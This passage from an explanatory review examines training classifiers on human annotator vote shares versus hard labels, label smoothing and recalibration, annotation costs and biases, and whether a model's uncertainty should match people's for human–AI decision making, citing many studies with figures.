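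The ImageNet-16H result is harder to trust. The baseline network trained only on undistorted photographs, but people voted only on distorted ones. A network that learned from those votes would also have trained on distorted images, which could have changed its uncertainty regardless of the votes. Also, if the researchers split the 4,800 pictures at random, about 99% of the test pictures would show a photograph that was also in the training set at another strength of distortion. The paper doesn't describe how they handled either problem.

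Mendes and colleagues also state that soft labels can improve calibration without lowering accuracy, but they give no figures for either. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh report that soft labels cut the calibration error from 0.070 to 0.019 compared with training on majority votes, and that accuracy was 86.9% instead of 85.7%.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, kept a large pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. They used 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to cover the full range of vote entropies, which may be why even their correlation for hard labels was relatively high. They report that soft labels cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes by 32% on average, but their figures are 32% for the pictures, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for a set of texts rated for politeness, which average about 20%. Their networks also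 began to overfit later in training with soft labels, as one would expect if hard labels encourage memorisation.

On ChaosNLI, the choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of labels. Kohli's DeBERTa model, trained on majority labels, did much better than the network that Singh and colleagues trained on human votes. Kohli's model had already been trained on other text inference data.

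Training on human votes doesn't always clearly improve results. On FER+, Inoshita and Ueno's network trained on vote shares did only slightly better than their ensemble trained on single labels.

### Equal softness for every item

*Label smoothing* is a much cheaper way to discourage certainty. It takes a share α of the probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

tᵢ = (1 − α) · [1 if i is the label, otherwise 0] + α/K

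With three classes and α = 0.3, label smoothing sets every target to 0.8 for the label and 0.1 for each alternative. The targets are equally soft whether or not people agree on a sentence's label. Kohli tried five values of α, and the correlations with vote entropy stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, no better than with hard labels. On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that label smoothing lowered the correlation from 0.290 to 0.212, and mixup lowered it to 0.250.

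Kohli also divided the items into thirds by vote entropy. On the most contested third, smoothing with α = 0.5 came closer to the votes than soft labels did (a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice as high as that of soft labels (0.265 against 0.121).

Kohli trained the models on 80 of the 100 votes per item and tested them on different items using the other 20 votes, to check that they had not just learned the habits of particular annotators. The correlation was 0.577 for soft labels, 0.425 for hard labels and at most 0.417 for smoothing.

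### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

Collecting votes can also correct wrong labels, which would improve a network even if it were not trained on the vote proportions. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of training on the proportions. They collected about six judgements per image for part of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for a set of computer-generated digits that blend two numerals. Annotators answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. The majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones.

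The researchers then compared networks trained on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. For LeNet, a small image network, the changes in test accuracy were, in percentage points:

| | From correcting the labels | From using soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, annotators disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Blended digits, annotators agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Blended digits, annotators disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

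When the original labels are poor, correcting them can therefore account for most of the apparent benefit of training on human votes. Correction probably explains little of the gain on CIFAR-10H, where the majority vote almost always matches the official label.

Soft labels also brought LeNet's predictions closer to people's answers on digits that annotators disagreed about. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on test images fell from 1.661 to 0.669 for handwritten digits and from 0.905 to 0.479 for blended ones.

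Pavlovic and colleagues also report correlations between a network's confidence and the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once. For a network with two hidden layers on the blended digits, the correlation was −0.72 with soft labels and −0.38 with majority labels. But they calculated confidence from the last five training passes, apparently on the training images themselves. A network that has just learned the votes for an image should match them, so these correlations are weak evidence of how the network would perform on new images.

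The blended digits came with soft labels produced by another network, which were a poor substitute for human votes. The uncertainty of networks trained on these labels had a correlation of −0.10 with human uncertainty. LeNet's divergence from people's answers on contested test images was 1.612, worse than when it was trained on single majority labels. AligNet's model-made targets did improve the match with people, but they came from a teacher network that had already been fitted to human judgements.

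### Predicting the spread of opinion without training on votes

Large training sets rarely come with human votes, so Zhou and colleagues tested how well a text-inference model trained on ordinary labels could predict vote shares. They used RoBERTa-Large and the three parts of ChaosNLI. Some methods used no votes, while others used the vote shares of 100 items outside the test set to choose a temperature (recalibration) or tune the dropout rate. In *distribution distillation*, the recalibrated model relabelled the whole training set with its own probabilities, and a new model learned from those. The table gives the results for the MNLI items.

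| Method | Divergence from the votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.802 | 63.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.732 | 62.6% |
| MC dropout | 0.581 | 62.3% |
| MC dropout with tuned rate | 0.330 | 49.8% |
| Recalibration | 0.187 | 63.2% |
| Distribution distillation | 0.188 | 63.7% |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.356 | 46.3% |
| Second group of people | 0.038 | 86% |

MC dropout was the best method that needed no votes, but by this measure it was still worse than giving every answer the same probability. A higher dropout rate brought it closer to the votes but greatly reduced accuracy. Recalibration with vote shares for 100 items did far better, though it adjusts only one number. Vote shares for just 10 items worked nearly as well, with a divergence of 0.194, compared with 0.370 when majority labels were used for all 100 items.

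However, recalibration can also put probability on the wrong answer. In one example, human votes were 33% entailment, 66% neutral and 1% contradiction. The recalibrated model gave 31%, 59% and 10%, which is close for the first two but ten times too high for contradiction. Recalibration also does not replace training on votes. After Kohli chose a temperature for each model to match vote shares, the best model with label smoothing had a divergence of 0.161, not far above the 0.127 of the model trained on votes, but its entropy correlation was much lower, at 0.494 compared with 0.654.

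Another option is to train a separate network to predict human doubt. In *Human Uncertainty Inference via Deterministic Ensemble Neural Networks*, Cha and Lee (2021) built a proxy ensemble network that learns people's uncertainty from little data. They tested it with 64 physicians who classified medical images and rated their confidence, and report that it predicted both the diagnoses and the range of uncertainty with high accuracy. Such a network could predict which scans doctors will be unsure about, while the classifier's confidence remains an estimate of how often the classifier is right.

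### The price of votes and the people behind them

Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50 to label 200 pictures, so 51 votes on one picture cost about 38 cents. At that rate, votes for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would cost about $19,000, not counting platform fees. The pay was low, at about $6 an hour, and experts such as radiologists would cost far more.

A few votes per item can still help considerably. With five votes per picture, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's soft-label networks achieved about two thirds of the reduction in cross-entropy that the full set of votes gave. Showing the network one of the five votes on each pass achieved about three quarters, although none of their comparisons with few votes is significant after correction for multiple tests. In text inference, Kohli got about half of the full improvement in entropy correlation with three votes per item. Pavlovic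 and colleagues conclude that six labels are enough for significant gains in calibration, but they did not test whether more would be better.

None of these studies tests whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes per item or on more items. For example, 100,000 votes could cover 10,000 pictures with ten votes each or 100,000 pictures with one vote each. The proof by Zhou and colleagues suggests that a network could also learn the right proportions from single votes, provided it doesn't memorise the labels. A project could save money by collecting extra votes only where the first few disagree, since Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the pictures contain most of the disagreement. Many projects already collect several labels per item but keep only the majority label, so keeping them all would cost almost nothing.

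A network trained on votes also learns the annotators' mistakes. One mistaken vote does little harm when a picture has many votes, but when an unambiguous picture has only five, it lowers the target for the correct label from 1 to 0.8. Careful quality control reduces the problem. When Zhou and colleagues checked 100 ChaosNLI items by hand, only four had more than 10 clearly wrong votes out of 100, and none had more than 16.

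More votes do not help if the annotators differ from the people the system will serve. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work on politeness ratings, which found that annotators' demographics influence their answers. Suppose 10% of one group and 60% of another would call a message rude. If four in five annotators come from the first group, the soft label for "rude" is 0.20, whereas equal numbers from each group would give 0.35. Neither figure matches either group's rate, and a network trained on the combined votes can't recover the difference between the groups. Kohli's test does not address this, because the 20 held-out annotators came from the same pool as the other 80.

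## Whether a model's uncertainty should match people's

Training a network on human votes tends to make it unsure about more of the items that people are unsure about, but this doesn't necessarily help its users. A match can make the model's confidence easier to interpret and help flag ambiguous items for review. However, a confidence score should be low when the model is likely to be wrong, and that can happen on items that people find easy.

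### Reasons to want a match

Moore and colleagues mention that if a model is unsure when a person would be, users can rely on expectations they have formed from dealing with other people. They also mention that if the model is unsure at other times, the person and the model can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) treat resemblance to people as a proxy for safety. Of their 900 test images, 300 are clear, realistic pictures of ten mammals, which a model should classify. It should abstain on 400 others, which show something else or are not realistic. The remaining 200 are cropped or corrupted, and the target for each is the distribution of 134 human judgements, including "can't tell". A model that confidently labels a picture nobody can recognise is probably guessing, so the target makes sense for most models. But a network that could reliably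 identify a heavily blurred zebra would score worse for being confident, even though it was right.

The case for matching people's uncertainty is stronger when human judgement defines the answer. No fact beyond people's judgement settles whether a message is rude, so a model that correctly forecasts a 60–40 split among people gives a moderator accurate information. For such questions, the ideal model is the oracle of Baan and colleagues, which predicts vote shares exactly. For a question such as whether a tumour is malignant, people's doubt is a good standard only if it tracks the errors that matter.

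### How well calibrated people are

Moore and colleagues calculated calibration errors for the older adults who answered their general-knowledge questions. For multiple choice, the error was 0.226 when they measured uncertainty by vote entropy and 0.210 when they used response time. For free answers, it was 0.445 with response time. Every model had an error of about 0.1 or less on the multiple-choice version by at least one measure, and the researchers conclude that models are usually better calibrated than people.

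The comparison is loose because the error was calculated differently for people and models. For people, it is the average gap between accuracy and confidence on each question. For models, it is calculated over bins of questions, so opposite gaps within a bin cancel. Two questions with a confidence of 0.7 and accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9 have an error of 0.2 by the first formula, but zero by the second if they share a bin.

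Vote entropy is also a poor substitute for confidence. If 70% of people choose the right answer and 10% choose each of three wrong ones, the normalised entropy is 0.68. Subtracting it from 1 gives a "confidence" of 0.32, which is 0.38 below the accuracy of 0.70, regardless of how sure the respondents felt.

People don't seem well calibrated when asked directly, either. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia, predictions of football games and awards, and a picture-guessing game.

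### What a reviewer adds

Suppose people are right on 95% of the items they find clear and 60% of those they find hard. If a system refers 20 items to a person, the person gets 19 right if all 20 are clear and 12 if all are hard. The benefit also depends on how many the model would have got right by itself:

| The 20 referred items | Model alone | Person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to people, model 50% right | 10 | 19 | +9 |
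| Hard for people, model 50% right | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Clear to people, model 95% right | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Hard for people, model 80% right | 16 | 12 | −4 |

A mismatch between the model's uncertainty and people's helps most when the model is uncertain about items that it gets wrong and people find easy. If the model is uncertain about clear items that it usually gets right, reviewing them wastes time.

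Ambiguous items can need a second opinion even when the model is confident. If a model is confident about a scan that divides radiologists 60 to 40, the scan may never reach a reviewer, just as some ambiguous images passed the confidence threshold in Singh and Pakrashi's test. One reviewer with 60% accuracy adds little, but the majority of five such reviewers would be right 68% of the time if they judged independently, and another scan might help more. A system could use two scores for such cases, one for the chance that the model is wrong and one for the chance that experts will disagree.

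### Combining human and model judgements

Earlier research had shown that combining classifiers helps most when their predictions are less correlated. In their 2022 study of distorted photographs, Steyvers and colleagues applied this idea to pairs of a person and a network, and asked when such a pair does better than two people or two networks. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) had already shown that human labels and network probabilities together were more accurate than either alone.

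For two equally able classifiers, the quantity that determines the pair's accuracy simplifies to

r = d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where d measures how well each classifier separates the right class from the wrong ones and ρ is the correlation between their scores once the true class is known. With a correlation of 1, the second classifier adds nothing. At 0.7, the study's estimate for two people, r is 1.08d. At 0.4, the estimate for a person and a network, it is 1.20d. Steyvers and colleagues therefore recommend that AI advice be as independent of human judgement as possible.

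The result doesn't rule out every kind of match between a network's uncertainty and people's. Because ρ compares class scores, a network could be unsure about the same pictures as people and still make different mistakes on them.

Confidence scores helped to settle disagreements. The table shows the accuracy of human–network pairs, with a correction for the classes each tends to confuse:

| Information combined | Mildest distortion | Strongest distortion |
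|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Labels and human confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Labels and network confidence | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Labels and both confidences | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Network confidence helped more than human confidence, probably in part because a network scores all 16 classes while a person gives one rating. Mixed pairs had an advantage only when the person and the network were similarly accurate, and a person paired with AlexNet, a weak network, did not always do better than two people.

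Later tests found smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Using confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

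People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the items. On the 122 items where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right and people got 28.4%, so referring all of them to people would have lost about 11 correct answers. This is an example of the case in the last row of the referral table. The participants were not experts, and experts might have done much better on the specialist questions.

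*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three of the studies. In a study of knee scans, radiologists were right 76% of the time, a simulated AI 80%, and radiologists with its advice 77%. Yet at least one of the two was right in 95% of cases. Both were wrong in 5.4%, close to the 4.7% expected if their errors were unrelated, so correlated errors do not explain why the radiologists gained so little from the advice.

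Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Judging by their counts, the larger problem seems to have been that clinicians didn't accept the AI's corrections. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the correct answer only 16% to 41% of the time.

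### Confidence that people can act on

Independent errors are useful only if the person can tell whose answer to trust. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated confidence may not be enough for this. As an illustration, suppose a doctor should give a treatment whenever it is more likely than not to help. The table shows how often it helps, with equal numbers of patients in each cell:

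| | AI confidence 0.4 | AI confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor less confident | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor more confident | 70% | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, because the columns average 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the rows average 45% and 55%. The best rule is to treat only when exactly one of them is more confident, which is the right decision for 75% of patients. But a reasonable doctor would be unlikely to withhold treatment because both were confident. If more confidence can never count against treatment, the best rule is right for only 70% of patients.

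Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence *human-aligned* if the chance of the outcome never falls when the person's and the AI's confidence both rise. Changing the four percentages to 30, 50, 50 and 70 would meet this definition. The doctor's and the AI's confidence are uncorrelated in both versions of the table, because every combination is equally common, so this kind of alignment doesn't require a model to be unsure about the same cases as people. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of human confidence.

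Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a randomly drawn card. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by showing some groups a skewed sample of the pile. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

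The skewed samples also changed how misleading the participants' own evidence was. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the card samples the same and adjusted only the AI's confidence to improve alignment. This raised the rate of best guesses by about 2 points.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. With four levels of human confidence and twelve of AI confidence, a user might have to learn the best decision for each of 48 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the user needs only one threshold for the AI's confidence at each level of their own, or four in all.

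### How people read a model's confidence

Chatbot users usually see an explanation rather than a probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. The models' internal confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

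Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated wording that matched the model's confidence by selecting the judgements of people who had seen phrases such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. These judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in the multiple-choice experiments, where people also chose an answer themselves, their accuracy did not improve. Most had little specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

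A displayed percentage may not make miscalibration obvious either. For the bachelor's thesis *Human-Centered Epistemic Uncertainties for Handwritten Digits*, Gentile (2025) asked 20 people to draw ten digits each. One of three models, chosen at random, classified each drawing and showed its confidence in every digit. The models, an ordinary network, MC dropout and a deep ensemble, were about equally accurate, at 76% to 79%. The ordinary network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 15.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the ensemble and 0.6 for MC dropout.

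Participants rated whether the top prediction, the alternatives and the confidence in each were appropriate, and whether the model was too confident given how clear the drawing was. None of the five ratings differed significantly between models, though the overconfidence rating came closest (p = 0.068). With about three drawings per person for each model, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also knew which digit they had drawn, so 99% confidence may have seemed appropriate to them whenever the prediction was right.

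Seeing a model's confidence can also change people's own confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after they stopped working with it. This effect was weaker when they learned immediately whether each decision was correct. Human and model confidence can therefore match because people have adopted the model's, which makes it harder to tell whether the person or the model is better at a given case.
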